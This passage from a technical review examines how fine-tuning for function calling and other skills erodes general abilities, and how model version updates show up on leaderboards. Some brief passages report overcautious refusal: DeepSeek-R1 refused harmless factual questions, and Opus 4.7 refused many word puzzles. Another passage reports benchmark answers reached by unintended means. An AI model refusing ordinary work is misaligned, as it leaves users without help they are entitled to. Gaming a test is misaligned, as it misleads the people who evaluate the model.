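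| Distance | SFT and RL models with equal KL divergence on the new task forget equally | One of them consistently forgets more at the same divergence |
| Capacity | Losses grow with the amount of new information and shrink in parents with spare room | A few thousand short examples cause large losses in a parent with spare room |

By these standards, misrecognition is the best-supported explanation for large, sudden losses, such as a fall to zero in mathematics after training on voice commands. Smaller losses seem to have more mixed causes. In the compass study, for example, scores on science questions fell even under likelihood marking, so a habit of replying with directions can't be the whole cause.

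Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on old ones. Settling the dispute over distance requires a study that records both in the same runs, with SFT and RL starting from the same parent model. This would show which measure tracks forgetting and whether RL still has an advantage when the distance is equal.

None of the five function-calling studies includes a recovery test like that of Zheng and colleagues, though one would take little compute. A few hundred more training steps on ordinary conversations without arithmetic would be enough for a first test of the Llama-3 model that lost 53 points on GSM8K. If its score returned to near the parent model's, that would mean function-calling training had hidden the model's arithmetic ability rather than removed it.

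## Experiments that try to keep the old abilities

If a model can learn the target skill and keep its other abilities, the losses described so far came from the training recipe rather than the skill itself. Researchers have tried taking smaller training steps, changing fewer weights, mixing in other data, and combining the fine-tuned model with another model. Several of these methods remove most of the loss, but they usually weaken the target skill somewhat or require more computing or time.

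### Smaller training steps

The simplest remedy is a lower learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, noticed that many reports of severe forgetting came from runs with learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002, and tried 0.000001 instead. Their main dataset, MedCalc, has about 10,000 clinical calculations with worked solutions. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version of each that scored best on MedCalc. They measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, leaving out HumanEval for Gemma. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

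| Method | MedCalc, lower rate (0.000001) | General, lower rate | MedCalc, higher rate (0.000005) | General, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on moving the weights (L2) | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Token reweighting (TALR) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Averaging weights with the parent (WiSE-FT) | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

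With ordinary SFT, the higher learning rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points, so most of that damage was avoidable. The lower rate probably still did some harm. Gemma3-4B scored 67.3% on the general tests after training at the lower rate, but 76.4% when Lin and colleagues averaged its weights with the original model's, which suggests that the original model was better than the fine-tuned one. The higher rate did less damage on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag than on tests that require a long written answer.

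The main cost is time. At the lower rate, Gemma reached its best MedCalc score only after about 12 passes.

The best learning rate also depends on the task. When Lin and colleagues trained a programming model on 395,000 mathematics problems, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance, and a rate ten times lower limited the gains in mathematics. A low rate also limited the target skill in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), where Qwen3-4B learned Galician, a language of north-western Spain. After ordinary SFT, the model beat the original in 89.0% of comparisons in Galician, adjusted for ties, but lost an average of 14.3 points on four general tests. With a small learning rate, it lost only 0.7 points but won 77.5% of the comparisons. With the paper's method, FINCH, which adapts the learning rate to the training loss, it won 90.0% and lost 2.4 points. The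 model could therefore have learned more Galician than it did at the small fixed rate, with little extra forgetting.

Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They measure how badly a model predicts a body of text by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that text. Suppose training improves this measure by a fixed amount $G$ on the target data, and each step moves the model's probabilities a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward that data. Under simplifying assumptions, the measure can worsen on general text by at most

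$$k_1G+k_2G^2\lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. The second term comes from side effects proportional to $\lambda^2$ at each step. With steps a tenth of the size, the model needs ten times as many, but each has a hundredth of the side effect, so the total is a tenth as large. The first term doesn't contain $\lambda$, so even tiny steps can't guarantee zero loss. The formula is also only an upper limit, and a lower limit on the damage doesn't by itself prove that the damage is smaller.

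A related result is that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of "hard" tokens per example, those the model gives a low probability. Lin and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they trained models to classify product search results. The lower learning rate was clearly better when the training answers included reasoning, but the two rates did about equally well when the answers were bare labels. By the same logic, bare function calls might tolerate a higher rate than calls preceded by long reasoning, though this study did not include function calling.

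The method that Lin and colleagues built on this idea, TALR, makes hard tokens count for less. It multiplies each token's loss by

$$w=p^{1/\tau}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives the token and $\tau$ is the median loss of the examples in the batch. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.01, the lowest weight allowed. The training software recalculates the weights at every step, so a hard token counts for more as the model learns to expect it.

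At the higher learning rate, TALR raised general ability from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.6 points. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate reached 69.2% general ability with almost the same MedCalc score, so changing the learning rate helped far more. TALR is also sensitive to $\tau$. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B never got above 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ could vary. Another method, DFT, uses almost the same weighting as TALR with $\tau=1$, based on the definition in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026). In the Galician experiment, DFT won 80.0% of comparisons and its general scores rose by 2.4 points. Ignoring hard tokens seems to do little harm when a model has already learned part of the material, but a lot of harm when the hard tokens are what it has to learn.

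### Fewer weights or chosen weights

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports an early comparison of LoRA and full-parameter training, using Llama 2 models trained on programming and mathematics. LoRA usually improved the target skill less than full-parameter training did, but it also did less damage to common-sense and science scores.

Later results support only parts of this. In the CITI experiments on function calling, LoRA forgot much less than full-parameter training and learned more. In the Galician experiment, LoRA learned about as much as ordinary SFT (90.5% of comparisons won) and forgot about as much (13.4 points), but its IFEval score fell by 45.6 points, compared with 25.1 for ordinary SFT. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more.

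The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. LoRA needs a much higher rate than full-parameter training, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 0.001 was close to the best rate for LoRA on every dataset it covers. Marek and colleagues used a rate 100 times lower, and Lin and colleagues used rates 200 and 1,000 times lower. The poor MedCalc scores for LoRA in the table above therefore probably come from too little training. One of LoRA's general scores is also suspect. Gemma with LoRA got 12.41% at both learning rates, although its MedCalc score rose from 22.3% to 38.6%. Forgetting would hardly have produced identical scores in both runs, so a fault in the test or the set-up is more likely.

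A more selective approach is to choose which weights to train. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *LoKI*, worked with the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that earlier research links to stored facts. Each of these networks expands the model's hidden state into a longer list of numbers, then compresses it with a matrix. Each row of that matrix produces one number of the output. LoKI looks for rows that contribute little to general knowledge and trains only those, in three steps:

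1. The software runs the parent on 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For each question, it scales every row's contribution from zero to full strength in seven steps and averages how strongly the model's answer responds.
2. For each question, it picks the rows with the lowest values in each layer, then counts how often it has picked each row.
3. It makes the most frequently picked rows trainable, with the same number in every layer, and freezes the rest of the model.

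The analysis took about 16 seconds per question, or about 13 hours in total, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one A100 graphics processor. It has to run only once for each parent model.

Wang and colleagues then trained this model on the ToolACE function-calling data in three runs, with 10%, 20% and 30% of the rows trainable. A fourth run combined LoKI with LoRA. All scores are percentages, and the last column shows the average relative loss on the six general tests.

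| Model | BFCL overall | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | HumanEval | IFEval | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | – | 65.8 | 84.5 | 73.9 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 79.8 | – |
| LoKI, 10% | 56.8 | 65.9 | 85.0 | 75.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 0.34 |
| LoKI, 20% | 58.2 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 0.93 |
| LoKI, 30% | 58.9 | 65.5 | 84.6 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 70.7 | 77.9 | 1.23 |
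| LoKI, 30%, with LoRA | 57.2 | 64.3 | 83.5 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.2 | 1.26 |

The models matched the official ToolACE-8B, a dedicated function-calling model, on BFCL. ToolACE-8B, which its developers trained with LoRA, scored 58.3% on BFCL but lost an average of 16.1% on the general tests. The comparison leaves out the parent's BFCL score, so it doesn't show how much the models improved at function calling. It is still the clearest evidence so far that a model can become good at function calling and keep almost everything these six tests measure.

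It is less clear why the method works. The number of trained weights can't be the reason, because the 30% version changes 563 million of them, about 13 times as many as the LoRA used for ToolACE-8B. Wang and colleagues credit the choice of rows, which they tested by setting rows to zero. Zeroing the 1% of rows with the highest values cut general scores by 36.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for the 1% with the lowest values. The ranking therefore does reflect how much rows contribute to general ability, but the "unimportant" rows still matter. Zeroing the lowest 1% reduced GSM8K from 84.5% to 57.9%, perhaps because a ranking based on MMLU barely reflects arithmetic.

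In a second test, spreading the changes evenly across layers helped more than choosing unimportant rows. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to rank search results, changing 10% of the rows each time. It lost 39.0% on average when they trained the highest-valued rows in the whole model, 30.5% with the lowest-valued rows, and 8.9% with the lowest-valued rows spread equally over the layers. A run with random rows spread equally over the layers would show how much the 13-hour analysis adds.

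A low learning rate may also explain some of the protection. In the same search-ranking experiment, the version with 30% of the rows lost only 0.5%, but its learning rate was less than half that of the 10% version. Wang and colleagues did not run ordinary full-parameter training on the ToolACE data at LoKI's learning rate of 0.000009, so the low rate could account for some of the protection there too.

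LoKI also slightly weakened an ability close to the target skill. BFCL's irrelevance tasks measure how often a model correctly makes no call, and all four models scored between 0.4 and 5.8 points lower than ToolACE-8B. Wang and colleagues treat the lower scores as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but they mean the models more often made a call when they should have made none.

### Mixing in other data

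The oldest remedy is to keep training the model on general data while teaching it the new skill. In *AgentTuning* (2023), Aohan Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat models on a mix of one part agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website, to four parts general conversation. The models improved as agents and largely kept their general scores. Models trained only on agent tasks did worse on unfamiliar kinds of agent tasks, so the general data also helped the target skill.

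Ran and colleagues mixed their phone requests with an equal amount of text from an open textbook collection. The table gives the average score on six general tests (MMLU, GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA) for the layout that puts function descriptions in the prompt.

| Parent | Before training | Function calls only | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 45.8 | 38.9 | 42.0 |
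| Gemma 2B | 46.6 | 39.4 | 43.7 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 46.7 | 44.9 | 46.0 |
| Fox-1 1.6B | 47.1 | 46.4 | 44.4 |

Three of the four models recovered between 46% and 62% of what they had lost. The fourth, Fox-1, had lost little to begin with and got worse. All four still made more than 99% of their calls correctly.

The most striking recovery came with the other layout, in which the prompt held no descriptions and the model learned to write one after the call. Qwen's GSM8K score had dropped from 33.7% to 3.5%, but with the mixture it was 32.8%. The textbook passages probably kept the model from treating every prompt as a phone request, since they could hardly have taught it that much arithmetic in one short training run. This time the mixture weakened the target skill somewhat, and the share of correct calls for requests in unfamiliar wording fell from 97.1% to 92.9%. An equal mixture also roughly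 doubles the amount of training.

Developers rarely publish the data they first trained a model on, which makes it hard for others to replay it. Marek and colleagues let the model write a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the special token that marks the start of a text, and it produced passages much like ordinary training data, including the opening of a medical paper, an account of the Cinderella story and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

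$$L_{\text{target}}+c\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is the usual SFT loss, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the KL divergence between the parent's and the new model's predictions on the replayed text, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the method that removed almost all of the loss when the model learned Verilog.

Ordinary next-token training on the replayed text is simpler than a KL penalty. When the parent model generated the text, both objectives push the model in the same direction on average. The KL penalty is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while ordinary training uses only the token that the parent generated.

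The choice between a KL penalty and next-token training matters more when the replayed text comes from another model's training data. With OLMo 3's data, the KL penalty still prevented nearly all forgetting, but next-token training caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training makes the model learn a second new kind of text, whereas the penalty only trains it to preserve its existing predictions. The same problem might explain why textbook passages hurt Fox-1.

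Lin and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and saw almost no benefit. They gave it a weight of only 0.001, whereas Marek and colleagues used 10 in several experiments. Lin and colleagues also trained on MedCalc alone, with no general text, and a penalty on clinical questions may do little to protect a model's predictions about anything else.

Replay needs extra computing because the replayed text must be generated and both models must process it. Marek and colleagues limited this by using one replayed passage for every four new ones. Replay can also save time, because in small models that learned Spanish after English, it allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, and the models reached the same level of Spanish sooner. There is little evidence for larger models. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters, and the Verilog experiment tested only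 multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning. Replayed text that looks like web pages and papers contains few conversations, so it may not protect a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

### Combining a specialist with another model

A developer can also let a specialist model lose general ability, then combine it with another model. The simplest method is to average the specialist's weights with its parent's. In the MedCalc experiments at the higher learning rate, this raised general ability from 38.1% to 64.4% but cut the MedCalc score from 55.8% to 40.1%. In the Galician experiment it didn't help, with an average loss of 15.1 points compared with 14.3 for ordinary SFT. Abro and Tahir had much better results with a plain average. Averaging takes almost no compute, but its effect is hard to predict.

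Distillation trains one model on the outputs of others. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it for DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025. The company trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks, then used them to generate training examples for one general model. According to its technical report, the general model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. This approach requires a full training run for each specialist and another for the final model. The evidence is also weaker than a controlled comparison because it comes from the developer's description of its own model.

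Tang and colleagues' method, SFT-as-context, leaves both models unchanged. The specialist answers the question first. The parent then receives the question and the specialist's answer, with an instruction to treat that answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The parent writes the final reply. The table compares the result with whichever of the two models did better alone, averaged over the same groups of models as before.

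| Test | Better model alone | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | specialist, 56.0 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | specialist, 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | parent, 71.3 | 69.8 |
| IFEval, programming models | parent, 75.0 | 74.8 |
| MathIF, all formatting demands met | parent, 50.1 | 45.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | parent, 95.9 | 93.1 |
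| ACPBench (planning) | parent, 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Non-English meals, average error (lower is better) | specialist, 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Non-English meals, reply in the user's language | parent, 77.3 | 73.7 |

On average, the method kept 92.0% of the specialists' gains and recovered 94.2% of their losses. The results on non-English meals are the most useful in practice, because a good reply needs both the specialist's estimate and the parent model's fluency in the language. Sending each question to the better-suited model would provide only one of these.

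Tang and colleagues also tested whether a second attempt at the question could explain the improvement. When the parent was given its own first answer about an English meal, its average error stayed at 36.6, compared with 18.4 when it was given the specialist's. When the specialist was given its own answer, it still acknowledged only 17.9% of requests that had nothing to do with food. The benefit therefore depends on having two different models.

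The second model doesn't have to be the parent. Google's commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 on English meals, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. Gemini's error fell to 14.1 when it received Qwen's answers as input.

For every request, the operator has to run two models and the user has to wait for both. Tang and colleagues call the overhead modest compared with running the specialist alone. That is plausible for reasoning models, whose first answer can run to thousands of tokens, but the delay is much greater than with the parent alone. For function calling, the first answer would be short, but the parent would have to copy or correct a call without breaking its syntax, and Tang and colleagues did not test this. Their method also does not reduce the specialist's forgetting, so it can't show whether one set of weights could hold both the old and new abilities.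 LoKI and replay are better evidence on that question.

### Losses that remain

Instruction following is the ability these methods most often fail to restore fully. All four LoKI models lost about two points on IFEval, while their GSM8K and HumanEval scores hardly changed. SFT-as-context left its largest gap on MathIF's formatting requirements. Tang and colleagues traced most of that gap to the 7-billion-parameter parent, which often returned only a boxed final answer, without the words or sections the prompt required. With a 32-billion-parameter parent, the average gap shrank from 7.5 points to 1.8.

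High learning rates also cause damage that no method has fully prevented. At the higher rate on MedCalc, Gemma scored 26.6% on the general tests after ordinary SFT and 34.3% with TALR. Averaging with the parent model raised the general score to 59.3% but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.1% to 46.4%. Replay allowed high rates in experiments by Marek and colleagues, but only in very small models.

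Few of these experiments measure conversational ability. This ability declined most consistently under LoRA in the CITI experiments, but neither the LoKI experiments nor those on learning rates and replay included MT-Bench or a similar test. A model that keeps its scores on all six of LoKI's benchmarks could still have become worse at conversation.

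## What leaderboards show when a model is replaced by a new version

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what they had trained a model on. When a company replaces a commercial model with a new version, outsiders usually see only two sets of scores. They rarely know which training data changed, or even whether the company trained the new version from the old one. In several releases, the company added or improved function calling while scores elsewhere went down. These look like trade-offs, but each has other possible explanations.

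### GPT-4's update of June 2023

The best-known case is gpt-4-0613, which succeeded gpt-4-0314 and was one of the two snapshots with which OpenAI introduced function calling. On 27 June 2023, OpenAI automatically switched every application using the undated name "gpt-4" to the new snapshot, and users began to ask whether the model had got worse. One widely reported test, in which GPT-4 seemed to have lost the ability to recognise prime numbers, had a flawed design, but the ratings from Chatbot Arena are harder to dismiss.

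Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the research group behind it, at first counted votes for two snapshots of GPT-4 as votes for a single model. LMSYS rated them separately in its *Chatbot Arena* update of late 2023, with the older snapshot at 1201 and the newer one at 1152.

The ratings predict how often one model will beat another. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

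$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 49-point lead gives the older GPT-4 an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-49/400})\approx 0.57$ against the newer one. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a 57% rate could mean that voters prefer the older version 40% of the time, prefer the newer one 26% of the time and call the rest ties.

LMSYS originally calculated its ratings with the Elo system used in chess, which adjusts both ratings after every contest:

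$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S-P(A))$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. Recent contests count for more, which makes sense for a chess player who improves but not for a fixed snapshot. LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for $P(A)$ but finds the ratings that make the whole record of votes most probable, regardless of the order in which the votes were cast. This method assumes that each model stays the same, so the two snapshots needed separate ratings. The newer one had nearly 12,000 votes, enough to keep the chance variation in its rating to a few points.

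The two snapshots had not competed at the same time, because the Arena lost the older one when OpenAI made the switch. LMSYS offered three possible explanations for the gap:

- The Arena's users might have changed their prompts or voting habits after June.
- The older snapshot had never faced the models that joined later, which might make the comparison unfair. The Bradley–Terry model allows for differences in opponents, but only by assuming that one number can describe a model's strength against all of them.
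- Users might really prefer the older snapshot.

To find out, LMSYS brought gpt-4-0314 back and collected 1,000 new votes on it, some from direct comparisons with its successor. It still performed well. This counts against the first two explanations, since the same voters were now judging both snapshots against the same competing models. But the re-test was small. If 100 of the votes came from direct comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate would be about ten percentage points, too wide to tell 57% from an even split.

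The re-test was possible only because OpenAI had kept the old snapshot available. The company had planned to withdraw it in September 2023 but extended support until at least June 2024 in response to customer feedback.

Even if users did prefer the older GPT-4, function calling may not be the reason. GPT-3.5 gained function calling in the same update, and its Arena rating rose from 1106 to 1112, which corresponds to a 50.9% win rate for the newer version. If training on function calls reliably made chat replies worse, GPT-3.5 should have declined too. This comparison is limited, though, because the same training can affect models very differently, as it did with Ran and colleagues' four phone models.

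The next version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, did decline. After more than 5,000 votes, LMSYS reported a "strange performance drop" that it could not explain. According to OpenAI, this version could write several function calls at once, had a special mode for producing JSON, and did 38% better on internal tests of following a format. The previous update had also added function-calling features, but it came with a slightly higher rating. The 1106 update also changed how the model followed instructions and gave it a longer default context, either of which might have affected users' votes.

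In a July 2023 note about possible losses, OpenAI gave function calling as its example of a significant improvement in gpt-4-0613. It also wrote that its evaluation methods were not perfect. OpenAI did not describe the training, so the cause of GPT-4's lower rating remains unknown.

The Arena records which reply people prefer, not whether a model has lost knowledge or skill. A mild loss of conversational skill, like the one after LoRA training in the CITI experiments, could lower a model's Arena rating, but so could shorter replies or more frequent refusals from a model that has lost no ability.

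### Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in under three months, dated 25 March, 6 May and 5 June 2025. It presented the May version mainly as an improvement in programming. It also promised developers fewer function-calling errors and better "trigger rates", meaning the model would more reliably make a call when one was needed. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Willison, 2025) quotes this part of the announcement.

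Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives scores for the March and May versions on eleven benchmarks. The May version did better on two and worse on nine. For the June version, the table adds two scores reported by the trade magazine R&D World and three from *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. All figures are percentages.

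| Test | March, Google | May, Google | June, R&D World | June, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.4 | 75.6 | – | 80 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code), whole file / changes only | 74.0 / 68.6 | 76.5 / 72.7 | 82.2 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 63.8 | 63.2 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.8 | 17.8 | – | 21 |
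| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.0 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 84 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 83.0 | – | – |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.9 | 50.8 | – | – |
| MMMU (reasoning about images) | 81.7 | 79.6 | – | – |
| Vibe-Eval (understanding images) | 69.4 | 65.6 | – | – |
| MRCR (finding details in long texts), 128,000 tokens | 94.5 | 93.0 | – | – |
| Global MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages) | 89.8 | 88.6 | – | – |

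Most of the drops are too small to mean much individually. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one point is about two questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the drop of 3.7 points is about one problem. Google averaged several runs on the smaller benchmarks, which reduces the effect of variation between runs, but the result still depends on a small set of questions.

Scores fell on all eight benchmarks outside programming, which is more convincing than any single drop. If the two versions were equally good, and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all eight would fall together about once in 256 comparisons. Google describes the two versions as similar across a range of capabilities, with a significant improvement in code. That reasonably describes the size of the changes, but it leaves out that nearly all were in the same direction.

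The drops are harder to connect with function calling. The model card has no function-calling benchmark, so outsiders can't tell how much that skill improved, if at all. Instruction following seems to have improved, although it is the ability that supervised fine-tuning on a narrow skill most consistently weakens. On Google's internal test of following instructions while staying safe, the March version scored 4.3% above the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and the May version 10.9% above it. Google did not publish what it changed in training, and improvements in web programming are at least as plausible a cause of the drops as function calling.

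Google also redirected the March version's preview name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to the May version, dated 05-06. Google mentioned this near the end of its announcement and told developers they did not need to do anything. Willison objected that a name with a date in it should not start pointing to a different model. An application's behaviour could change overnight without anyone editing it. Anyone who later used the old name for a "before" measurement would have compared the May version with itself. In 2023, OpenAI had redirected only undated names.

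Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) gave 19 June as the withdrawal date for the May version, two weeks after the next version came out. Artificial Analysis confirmed that the May version had regressed on some evaluations and found that the June version fixed those regressions and improved on the March release. SiliconANGLE's *Google revamps Gemini 2.5 Pro again, claiming superiority in coding and math* (2025) reports that the June version's rating was 24 points higher than the May version's in the Arena and 35 points higher in WebDev Arena, a similar contest for web programming. By the rating formula, these gains correspond to win rates of about 53% and 55% over the May version. Google had also changed the style and structure of the replies in response to feedback, so some voters may have preferred the June version for its presentation.

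The two June GPQA Diamond scores for the same model differ by 2.4 points, more than twice the drop between March and May. Differences in prompts, settings and marking can easily produce such a gap, so a small recovery is credible only if one tester measured both versions in the same way. The change on Aider Polyglot is larger, and the June score is higher than the scores of both earlier versions in either editing format.

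The June version was better at both programming and science, which suggests that the losses in May were not necessary for better programming. It may have improved partly by reasoning for longer, and Artificial Analysis notes that users could vary how much it reasoned.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its weaker function calling

Training a model for another skill can also weaken its function calling. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares it with DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, on twenty benchmarks. R1 did better on eighteen, often by a wide margin, such as 79.8% to 39.2% on AIME 2024. None of the twenty tested function calling, but in the section on limitations DeepSeek wrote, without giving figures, that R1 fell short of V3 at function calling, conversations with several turns,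 complex role-playing and JSON output.

It would be natural to conclude that reasoning training had damaged V3's function calling, but V3 is not R1's parent. DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and R1 went through four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on several thousand long examples of reasoning gave the base model a readable style.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic.
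3. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 others, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole collection.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek says the 200,000 other examples cover areas such as writing, factual questions and translation, but doesn't mention function calls. If few of the examples included function calls, R1 may never have learned function calling as well as V3 did, which would produce the same gap between the two models as forgetting it.

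DeepSeek does know the cause of one of the two lower scores. R1 got 63.7% on a Chinese test of short factual questions, compared with 68.0% for V3. According to DeepSeek, the safety part of the last stage had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and without it the model could have scored over 70%. Someone who saw only the R1 and V3 scores might have concluded that R1 knew fewer facts.

The other lower score was on IFEval, where R1 got 83.3% and V3 got 86.1%. The difference is about 15 prompts out of 541 and could be chance. DeepSeek's commentary calls R1's result "impressive" and attributes its "improvements" on the test to training on instructions, but only the table shows that R1 scored lower than V3.

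Later releases closed the gap in function calling without getting worse at reasoning. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* describes how the first update to R1, in May 2025, added JSON output and function calling. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%. The new version also wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem on that test, up from 12,000, so the gain in mathematics came with much longer reasoning.

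DeepSeek then combined reasoning and tool use in a single line of models. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes V3.1-Terminus as a hybrid that can answer with or without reasoning and can use tools in either mode. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) finds that V3.1 was significantly better than the original V3 at tasks with several tool calls, and attributes this to further training, since the architecture had not changed.

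In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported scores of 63.8 for airlines, 81.1 for shops and 96.2 for telecoms on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service with tools. The model's reinforcement learning had not included the tools in these tests, so its skill carried over to unfamiliar ones. But while reasoning, the model often checked its own work repeatedly until the conversation exceeded the 128,000-token limit, which lowered some of its scores.

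By 2026 DeepSeek was relying on tool calls for search. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares letting the model choose its own searches with having software retrieve documents for the same model by a fixed procedure. Letting the model choose won 56% to 62% of comparisons in three groups of questions, and the fixed procedure won 17% to 22%. This is only indirect evidence about R1's old weakness, but a model that was poor at calling functions would be unlikely to benefit so much from controlling its own searches. The first R1's weakness therefore seems to have come from its training and not from a lasting conflict between reasoning and function calling.

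### Version pairs from 2026

When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, there was a much larger fall than in any of the Gemini replacements. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a developer's summary of Anthropic's own results, gives both models' scores. The table adds two scores, for computer use and structural biology, from *Opus 4.7 Part 2* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

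| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 80.8 | 87.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Structural biology | 31 | 74 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (research in several steps) | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 93.0 | 92.0 |
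| MRCR, eight similar passages in 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| MRCR, eight similar passages in a million tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 |

In this form of MRCR, a long text contains eight similar passages and the model has to find the right one. A fall of 33 or 46 points is far too large to be chance. The likely cause is that Opus 4.7 doesn't support the large, fixed budget of reasoning tokens that Opus 4.6 could use, and instead sets the length of its own reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz believes the older model's high score depended on that budget. The system card supports this, reporting that Opus 4.6 with 64,000 tokens of reasoning is clearly better at this kind of search. It also reports that Opus 4.6 gained more from extra computing on BrowseComp.

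If this explanation is right, Opus 4.7 may still be able to find the passages but doesn't use enough reasoning to do so. Running both models with equal amounts of reasoning would test this. The distinction matters less to users because they can't restore the old reasoning budget in the new model, so the change still counts as a regression.

Anthropic had already revised the baseline for the smaller fall on BrowseComp. The *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* lowered the older model's score from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better check found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. The correction is much smaller than the 4.4-point drop, but corrections like this can shift a comparison even when neither model changes.

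Independent tests of Opus 4.7 also gave mixed results. Mowshowitz quotes Lech Mazur, who runs his own benchmarks. In one of them, Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the word puzzles. It got 90.9% of the rest right, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6, but the comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same puzzles. On a test of recognising what several examples have in common, it refused nothing, yet the score still fell from 80.6 to 72.8. Refusals therefore explain only some of the low scores, and the cause of the rest is unknown. Opus 4.7 did improve at persuasion and at a bargaining game about buyouts.

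None of this is visible in the overall indices. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 4.7 at 57 and Opus 4.6 at 53, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page gives the new model an index of 157, one point more than Anthropic's model from February 2026. A combined score can easily hide a large loss. If nine of ten tests rise by 5 points and the tenth falls by 33, the average still rises by 1.2 points.

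In November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and then Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon slightly higher, with a cost per task about 17% lower. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite order on 206 professional tasks, with 10.9% for Carbon and 10.1% for Neon. That difference is less than two tasks, so there may be no real loss, or Neon may have improved in some fields and got worse in others.

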